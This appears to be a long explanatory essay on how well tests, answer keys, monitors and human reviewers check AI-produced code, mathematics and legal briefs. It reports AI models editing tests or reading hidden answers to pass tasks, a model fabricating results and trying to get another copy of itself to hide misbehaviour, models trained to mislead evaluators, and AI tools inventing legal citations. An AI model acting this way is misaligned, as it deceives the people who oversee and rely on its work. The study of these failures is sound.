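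The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the entire set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. OpenAI's totals are similar, at roughly 23% and 25%, after excluding tasks counted because their tests were too lenient.

OpenAI attributes the overly strict tests to the purpose they were written for. A developer who adds tests to a pull request wants to confirm one particular change, which she has usually discussed at length with colleagues, and isn't trying to set a standard that every correct solution would meet. Her tests may work well for her project and still be unfair to someone who sees only the problem description.

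The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587, and failed about 144. A model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks if 200 were broken, and at least 105 if 249 were. Some of these passes may be false acceptances. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

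### Tests that accept inadequate code

False acceptances are harder to count, because nobody has a reason to recheck a patch that passes. One way is to write more tests. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, about eighty-fold. The pass rates of the models of the time fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on the measure. Those models and problems are now outdated, but newer benchmarks have the same weakness. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents and researcher judged that 4.1% of the tasks had tests that would pass an incomplete fix, while the engineers judged that 9.4% did.

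More tests can't reveal everything that is wrong with a patch, because some faults don't affect what the program does. In a 2025 study, METR therefore compared test results with a reviewer's verdict. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent couldn't see the human developers' tests, and its patches passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches by hand, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

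| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Verbose, brittle or hard to maintain | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Four patches are far too few to give a reliable rate. Still, apart from the main function, the patches that passed had much the same faults as those that failed, so one could learn little about the rest of the work from the test results. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that human developers had spent on the original tasks.

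The agent's code for splitting text sets a count to one more than the number of breaks in the text, then checks whether the count is zero, which can never happen. A person reading the code can spot this useless check, but a test of the output can't detect it because it doesn't affect the output.

A larger study used maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 of the human patches that the projects had originally merged, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of these human patches, so their verdicts vary a good deal. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%.

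Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without it, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code and failing to solve the reported problem. The tests cover only behaviour, so a rejection for style doesn't contradict them. But a patch rejected for breaking other code or leaving the problem unsolved passed the tests even though it does the wrong thing.

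The models may be capable of better work than the study shows. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after review. METR expects better instructions to remove many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

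Some evidence suggests that the problem has outlasted those models. In June 2026 Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, published FrontierCode, a benchmark based on more than 20 maintainers' criteria for merging code. The best model scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest tasks, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog. Because it covers only the hardest tasks, this score can't be compared with METR's averages, but it suggests that stronger models still fail to meet maintainers' standards on difficult work. Each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task writing the criteria. Ordinary tests take less time to write because they check less.

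METR also looked for false rejections. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a patch for only one problem. OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, but a faulty test doesn't necessarily reject a correct patch. A test that requires a particular function name is faulty even if every patch that fails it is also wrong for some other reason. METR's sample was also small and not random.

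### Answer keys

An answer key is the simplest kind of test, with one question and one expected answer. It checks only the final result, so it accepts a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. If the key is wrong, it rejects every correct answer and accepts its author's mistake.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, shows how often this can happen even with expert authors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it scores one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update of 12 June, which followed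 human review, addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

If all of those errors had made the expected answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. The actual loss was probably smaller, since some corrections may not have changed the answer. The harder the problems, the fewer people can notice a mistake in the answer key. The AI-assisted review helped because the authors have a reason to recheck a problem when a model's answer differs from theirs.

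An unsolved problem has no answer key, but Lean's kernel can check a proof without one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, requiring them to prove or disprove each one in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four systems solved none.

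## What happens when the work is optimised to pass the check?

GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of the 68 Erdős problems, but its two proofs are credible because Lean's kernel very rarely accepts a false proof. If Astra had made one attempt at each problem and the checker had wrongly accepted 2% of bad answers, the checker would have passed 1.3 wrong answers on average along with the two right ones, even with no attempt to deceive it. A reader couldn't have told the right answers from the wrong ones.

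### How much of the accepted work is correct?

Let *p* be the generator's success rate, *a* the share of correct work that the verifier accepts, and *b* the share of wrong work that it accepts. A fraction *pa* of all attempts is then correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*b* is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempts when the verifier accepts all correct work (*a* = 1) and 2% of wrong work (*b* = 0.02).

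| Success rate *p* | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 20 | 34% |
| 0.001 | 1 | about 20 | 5% |

The verifier is the same in every row, but its verdict becomes less reliable as the task gets harder, because more of the work it checks is wrong. For 98% of accepted work to be correct at *p* = 0.01, the verifier could accept only about one in 5,000 wrong answers. A test suite that has worked well on routine tasks may therefore be nearly useless on the tasks its users most want to delegate.

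False rejections matter too, though less. If the verifier accepted only half of the correct work, the share of accepted work that is correct would fall from 34% to 20% at *p* = 0.01. But if the verifier never accepts incorrect work (*b* = 0), all accepted work is correct, even if the generator rarely succeeds and the verifier rejects much of the correct work. A proof assistant comes close to this, apart from bugs like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

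### Trying again until something passes

A generator that fails the check can try again, and a computer can do this thousands of times, which makes it more likely that some attempt will pass. But if every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, work that passes on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be correct as work that passes on the first.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about language models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* be the chance that one attempt passes. If the generator may make up to *N* attempts and one of those that pass is submitted, the submitted answer is correct with probability

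(*pa* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is the share given earlier. The second is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the product approaches the first factor but never exceeds it. Here are the results for *p* = 0.01, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.02.

| Attempts allowed | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Nothing passes | Correct, if the verifier were perfect |
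|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 17.3% | 73.9% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 31.9% | 63.2% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 33.6% | 66.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

With ten attempts, the imperfect verifier finds almost as many correct answers as a perfect one. Iyengar proves that this holds in general for small numbers of attempts, which may be why the problem is easy to overlook in a trial run. Wrong answers are present from the start, but someone who counts only successes won't see them.

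Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on two sets of short programming problems, including HumanEval. They used each set's original tests as the verifier and the much larger EvalPlus suites to decide which programs were correct. Among the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. For some of the weaker models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. They also scored each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong program that passed as a loss of 4. With this scoring, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if running the models were free.

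In practice, the share of passing answers that are correct falls with repeated attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of the tasks have *p* = 0.5 and half have *p* = 0.01, with the same verifier as before. Then 94% of the answers that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 36% of those that first pass on the tenth, because by then nearly all the unsolved tasks are hard ones.

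Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect in mathematics by having human experts recheck answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the answers accepted on the second attempt, 35% of those accepted on the third or fourth, and 49% of those accepted on the fifth to eighth. So the number of failures before a success is useful to a verifier's user, but it is lost if the record keeps only the successful attempt.

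### When training uses the check

The value of *b* depends on what produced the work as well as on the verifier, though the calculations so far treat it as a fixed property of the verifier. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer crude mistakes, so a larger share of its mistakes are the kind that a short test suite misses.

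This can be true even though Stroebl and colleagues found a larger share of wrong programs among the weaker models' accepted work, because that share also depends on *p*. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, these values of *b* make 97% of the stronger model's accepted programs correct and 88% of the weaker model's. But a developer who measured *b* on last year's model and assumed it still held would be far too confident in the new model's accepted programs.

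Training on the verifier's verdicts can raise *b* much further, because it reinforces right and wrong answers equally if they pass. To illustrate this with a simplified calculation, we can take the generator with *p* = 0.01 and assume that training makes every passing attempt more likely, relative to every failing one, by the same factor.

| | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
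| Before training | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 2% |
| Passing attempts 20 times as likely, relative to failing ones | 12.8% | 25.3% | 61.9% | 29% |
| Passing attempts 1,000 times as likely | 32.5% | 64.3% | 3.2% | 95% |

The pass rate climbs from 3% to 97%, while the share of work that is correct rises from 1% to about a third. The verifier has not changed, but it now accepts 95% of the model's wrong work instead of 2%, so it is almost useless as a check on this model.

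Real training can go better or worse than this. If practice on some tasks teaches a skill that carries over to others, correct work becomes more common. If the model instead finds one way to pass the check on many tasks, each of those tasks reinforces it. AI researchers call scoring well on the check without doing the intended task *reward hacking*.

Rao and colleagues offer some evidence that answers accepted only after many attempts make poor training material. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. Allowing up to 16 attempts per problem instead of two raised the number of training examples from 5,246 to 16,241, but the trained model's average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.7 to 20.7. The difference is small, and wrong answers among the examples may not fully explain it. Rao and colleagues also argue that training becomes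 unstable when a model learns from answers it would almost never give.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Reward hacking is hard to count in ordinary work because a program that exploits the tests and one that solves the problem both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradict the task. In the "one-off" version, one expected result is wrong. For example, a function described as returning 2 must return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible results. The models were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were faulty, so any pass breaks the instructions and the ideal score is zero.

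On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 shorter, self-contained problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly passed by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. More capable models generally passed more often, though the newer Claude models passed less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

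The conflicting version gives clearer evidence because no honest interpretation can reconcile two tests that contradict each other. When one expected value disagrees with a description, a programmer might honestly conclude that the description is out of date. Some models gave reasons of this kind, such as compatibility with older software, and the researchers couldn't tell whether these were excuses or misunderstandings.

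These figures don't measure how often the models cheat on ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of training, since it tests finished models. Still, it shows that by 2025 a leading model could pass by exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem, even when its instructions forbade this.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In some runs the model obtained source code that revealed the expected answer, or information about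 hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends on how these runs are counted.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest of the three figures is about the same as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The highest is at least 23 times as large, and METR says it is far beyond what its tasks can measure. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

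Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model passes the check rather than how well it does the task, and gives the same figure an evaluator would get without inspecting any runs. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. If the model also tends to cheat where it would otherwise fail, the remaining runs will overstate its ability.

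All three estimates also assume that METR found the cheating. Any that it missed counts as honest success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. OpenAI has acknowledged the behaviour as well: R&D World quotes its published safety document for GPT-5.6, which mentions "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

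### People as the check

People can be the verifier too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model earns rewards for answers that people are predicted to like. They trained small models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. They rewarded the models for programs that passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by trying a few simple inputs.

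Paid evaluators then judged work the models had produced before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They approved more of the work produced after training, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns show how often they accepted wrong work on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
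|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

This looks like a direct measurement of *b* rising under training, and others have cited it that way. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on training rewards, treats it as compelling confirmation that such training can make a model more persuasive but no more accurate.

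A later attempt to reproduce the result casts doubt on how far it applies. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the story text. Such a reward model accepts right and wrong answers about equally often, so *a* ≈ *b* and the share of accepted work that is correct is about *p*. A model trained against it could learn to sound convincing but had almost no opportunity to learn to answer correctly.

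Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and replaced the original language model with a newer one that could read them. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the original model failed to improve, but does not by itself explain the reward hacking.

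The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming setting, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, which is a less serious fault. The researchers who ran the replication accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute that ordinary RLHF produces the effects that Wen and colleagues measured. The human evaluators were fooled more often, but by models whose training had made honest success nearly impossible. The replication also provides a counterexample to the simplified calculation above, since training against an imperfect reward model made the answers much more accurate once that model had access to the evidence.

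### Making the check harder to exploit

Hiding the tests is the simplest remedy. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, it cut the pass rate on impossible tasks to almost zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance. This reduced cheating most for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop other methods of cheating. Hiding tests also only works if the model cannot access them, and in METR's evaluation some were still accessible.

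Hidden tests offer less protection during training. The model never sees them, but it is rewarded for passing them, so training reinforces whatever passes. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment suggests that this effect can spread to new tests of the same kind. After training on two simple tests per problem, the model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator had just made up, whereas before training its wrong programs had usually failed the first one.

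Developers can also let the model end a task by flagging it for a person instead of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on the short conflicting problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench ones. Both measures can reduce how often a model exploits the check, but they don't make the check harder to exploit.

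A second check lowers *b* itself but, as with proof checkers, only if it makes different mistakes from the first. At *p* = 0.01, adding a second verifier that also accepts 2% of wrong work, but whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would raise the share of accepted work that is correct from 34% to 96%.

Iyengar's data on eight AI judges show how much this condition matters. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of all wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The system was therefore no better at finding correct answers. On difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by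 a quarter.

Another kind of check could examine how the model worked instead of what it produced. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the records of runs that had passed impossible tasks. The models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where they sometimes accepted plausible excuses. In the running example, a monitor that misses 35% of wrong work would still raise the share of accepted work that is correct from 34% to 59%, if it rejected no correct work and its errors were unrelated to those of the tests.

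The last remedy is to keep some checks out of training, so that training can't teach the model to pass them. There is less evidence for this remedy than for the others. OpenAI told METR that it does not train its models against their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before answering, because training that punished suspicious reasoning might teach a model to hide it. METR found the model's misbehaviour fairly overt, and took this as a sign that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR was judging one model, without comparing models trained both ways. It also reports that OpenAI had seen the model try to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, so the policy did not prevent every attempt at concealment.

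A check can become less reliable even if it is kept out of training. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the first to pass is resampling against that check, and the ceiling on resampled answers applies to models too. For this reason, METR would not necessarily be reassured if future models misbehaved much less. The models might have improved, or rounds of training and correction might have selected for misbehaviour that the monitoring misses. METR thinks that an evaluator who only tests the finished model cannot tell which has happened, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

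## How much of a legal brief can be checked without a lawyer's judgement?

A *brief* is a written argument that a lawyer files to persuade a court to rule for her client. In the United States, where this section's examples come from, it usually sets out the facts, states the rule of law she wants the court to apply, and supports that rule with *authorities*, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions. She must not mislead the court, and under the American Bar Association's model rules she must also disclose a controlling decision that goes directly against her if the other side has missed it.

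A brief should make the best honest case for the client. That is the closest thing it has to a specification, and no program can test for it. But a clerk can check some of the many smaller claims in a brief.

### One paragraph, taken apart

Suppose Ms Ortiz slips on ice outside her flat and sues her landlord, Mr Reed, who asks the court to end the case without a trial. Her lawyer's brief in reply includes this paragraph, in which the decisions and the law reports are invented:

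> Mr Reed had a duty to clear the ice. A landlord "must take reasonable care to keep shared paths safe". *Hale v. Brook Homes*, 212 Rep. 340, 344 (2009). That duty covers ice as well as broken paving. *Dunn v. Marsh*, 230 Rep. 118, 121 (2014). No court in this state has excused a landlord who knew about ice and left it. Mr Reed knew, because Ms Ortiz emailed him two days before she fell (Exhibit C). Even if he was entitled to some time to act, two days was enough.

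The numbers after *Hale* mean that the decision starts on page 340 of volume 212, and that the quoted words are on page 344.

| Claim or choice | How to check it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The brief is short enough and on time | Count the words and compare the dates | A clerk or a program |
| *Hale* and *Dunn* exist | Look them up | A complete set of law reports |
| The quotation from *Hale* is exact | Compare it with page 344 | A copy with the official page numbers |
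| Ms Ortiz emailed two days before she fell | Read Exhibit C and the accident report | Ordinary reading |
| *Hale* and *Dunn* are still good law | Find later decisions that mention them | A specialised database and some legal reading |
| *Dunn* extends the duty to ice | Read *Dunn* and work out what the court decided | Legal training |
| No court in the state has excused such a landlord | Search for a decision that did | A thorough search and legal training |
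| Two days was enough, and the brief should say so last | Compare this argument with the ones the lawyer could have made | The judgement that wrote the brief |

A clerk can go wrong on the row about what *Dunn* decided without noticing. Suppose *Dunn* was about a flooded stairwell, and the judge remarked on page 121 that ice would be no different. The case exists, the page is right, and the judge did write those words. But lower courts don't have to follow a remark that the decision didn't depend on, so *Dunn* gives Ms Ortiz much less support than her lawyer claims. Spotting this takes legal training, but less skill than writing the brief. The check is also independent of the lawyer, because her mistakes can't change what the judge wrote in 2014.

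The statement that no court has excused such a landlord is another "there is none" claim, easier to refute than to prove. The legal system has an advantage over most fields here, because it gives the search to someone who wants to find a counterexample. Mr Reed's lawyer will look for a contrary decision, and if she finds one, the judge only has to read it. If she finds none, how much the judge learns depends on how well she searched. Companies that sell legal databases offer to take over such searches. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a test of AI tools that survey the statutes of many states, notes that vendors promise users everything on their topic and calls for rigorous tests of that promise.

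The last row covers choices more than claims. Ms Ortiz's lawyer could have argued that the lease required Mr Reed to salt the path, but she left this out because another clause in the lease limits his liability. She also conceded that he may have been entitled to some time, which may have made her client look reasonable or given away a point she could have won. To check these choices, someone has to imagine the other briefs she could have written and estimate how this judge would have reacted to each, which is the same work she did when writing this one.

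### Invented decisions

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline, a judge found in 2023 that two New York lawyers had relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin counts ten such decisions in *AI Hallucination Cases*. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and had accepted its answer that it was. A search of a legal database would have been an independent check, unlike asking ChatGPT. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

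Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-software company. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such falsehoods, so the database misses errors that nobody noticed. Part of the growth may also come from judges and volunteers looking harder.

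Newer models still don't reliably avoid citation errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and looked up every case the models cited. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from 2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a document with fifteen citations would have a 17% chance of containing at least one error at the GPT-4o rate and a 64% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones.

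Looking up a case is easy, but someone has to do it. Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026) describes a California dispute in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm and the judge were supposed to be further checks, but the firm didn't notice the error and repeated the citations, including in a draft order that the judge signed. Judges have made such mistakes themselves. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi court order, drafted by a law clerk with AI, that cited an appeal decision that doesn't exist. In October 2026 the appeal court took the case away from the judge.

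A missing search result doesn't prove that a case was invented. In their tests of AI citation checkers, Liu and colleagues found 132 genuine citations that returned no results in CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5, which more often looked elsewhere before deciding, flagged 25.0%. A checker with a complete database would avoid most of these false rejections, but in the United States that usually means paying for a commercial service. In Canada, a free database covers nearly all recent judgments, and one Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

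The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misdescribed real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026). These are shares of the errors that people caught, and invented cases are the easiest to catch. If courts noticed 80% of invented cases but only 30% of misdescribed ones, misdescribed cases would be the more common of the two.

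Courts also find it simpler to punish the clearest errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a New York judge who fined a lawyer $2,500 for citing invented cases. He did not fine her for citing real cases and completely mischaracterising what the courts had decided, although he called such citations "grossly misleading" and perhaps deserving of sanctions too. A new Florida court rule requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). It's less clear whether the rule also requires them to check that each authority supports the argument.

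### Real decisions that do not support the claim

A lawyer might write that the losing side in a federal civil case has 30 days to appeal, and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule exists and does give 30 days, but the statement is too broad because the limit is usually 60 days when the federal government is a party. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) uses this as an example of a real, relevant source that doesn't justify the claim attached to it. Whether a source justifies a claim depends on its words and its status, and on the place, the date, the court and the stage of the case.

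Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) published the best-known measurements of such errors in *Hallucination-Free?*. In spring 2024 they put 202 legal questions to three AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main American providers. These tools retrieve documents from a legal database and write an answer from them. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Between 17% and 33% of answers were hallucinations, depending on the tool. Lawyers marked the answers by hand, and another person who independently marked 48 of them agreed with the original verdicts 85.4% of the time.

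Many of the faulty answers would have passed a check for invented cases. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to a case in which the Supreme Court had held the opposite. The LexisNexis tool relied on a California decision and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, though *Lopez* had overruled that decision. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every question would be hallucination-free in the same sense.

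Those figures describe products from 2024, and there is little to replace them with. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, found only a few studies of legal AI, each a snapshot of particular tools on a different task, and reported that research appears slowly while the tools change fast. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters didn't take part in an October 2025 comparison by the testing company Vals AI (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). In that comparison, law firms and academics marked answers to 210 research questions blind, using a detailed rubric. Lawyers scored 71% for accuracy and ChatGPT 80%, but ChatGPT scored only 70% for the quality of its sources, so its right answers often cited weaker authority than they needed.

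In tests by Liu and colleagues, an AI agent based on GPT-5, with access to legal and web searches, checked citations and caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page references. About six in ten of its flags were false alarms. The figure for misdescribed cases may overstate the agent's ability, because 258 of the 300 AI-written summaries of decisions in the test were wrong, so a checker that flagged every summary would have been right 86% of the time. Wrong page references were hard to catch partly because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers.

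*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) removed that obstacle by giving models the text of the cited page. It took real citations from court opinions and briefs, then swapped the case for an unrelated one or changed only the page number. The table shows results for four of the models on briefs. The last two columns apply those rates to a brief with 40 citations of this kind, two of which have the wrong page.

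| Model | Wrong cases caught | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, out of 2 | Sound citations flagged, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 79.6% | 50.8% | 1.6 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 82.0% | 14.4% | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 82.7% | 11.9% | 1.7 | 4.5 |

A lawyer who used Gemini 3.1 Pro would need to look at about six citations instead of 40, but would still miss a wrong page about one time in six. This helps someone who can read a decision, but doesn't replace her. The models usually missed a wrong page because it was about the same topic. When told to check for support on the page itself, they caught more errors but also flagged more sound citations.

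Verma's test is artificial, as he acknowledges, since people don't make mistakes by shifting page numbers at random. Sometimes a neighbouring page also supports the point, so the model was right to accept it. Three legal analysts who marked a sample agreed with his labels for briefs 84% of the time, so part of the apparent error rate may come from the labels.

### Does winning show that a brief was good?

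A court's decision is a weak check on a brief, even though winning is what the client paid for and a layperson can read the result. The decision comes only once, months or years after the lawyer files the brief, and many cases settle without one. It also depends on the facts, the law, the judge and the opponent, so a strong case can win despite a poor brief.

Lawyers have won despite false citations in their briefs. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found made-up quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented and fined him $1,000, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP, the news agency that supplied the article, that some lawyers in his database won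 "because they were right on the merits".

Suppose half of all briefs are good, and that a good brief wins 60% of the time and a bad one 50%. A brief that wins is then good with probability

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 55%

so a win raises the chance that the brief was good from 50% to only 55%. This is the earlier formula for the share of accepted work that is correct, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5. Ten points is an optimistic guess at how much a brief matters, and even with a difference that large, a researcher comparing good and bad briefs would need about 390 of each for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance.

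To relate writing to results, researchers therefore have to collect many briefs. In 2008 Lance Long and William Christensen counted intensifiers, words such as "clearly" and "very", in appeal briefs. Heavy use was generally associated with losing, especially for appellants, the side that brought the appeal. But when the judges' opinion also used many intensifiers, appellants who used many did better. In 2011 the same researchers found no significant link between a brief's readability score and success on appeal. In 2018 Shaun Spencer and Adam Feldman found that in trial courts, the side asking for judgment without a trial tended to win more often if its brief was more readable.

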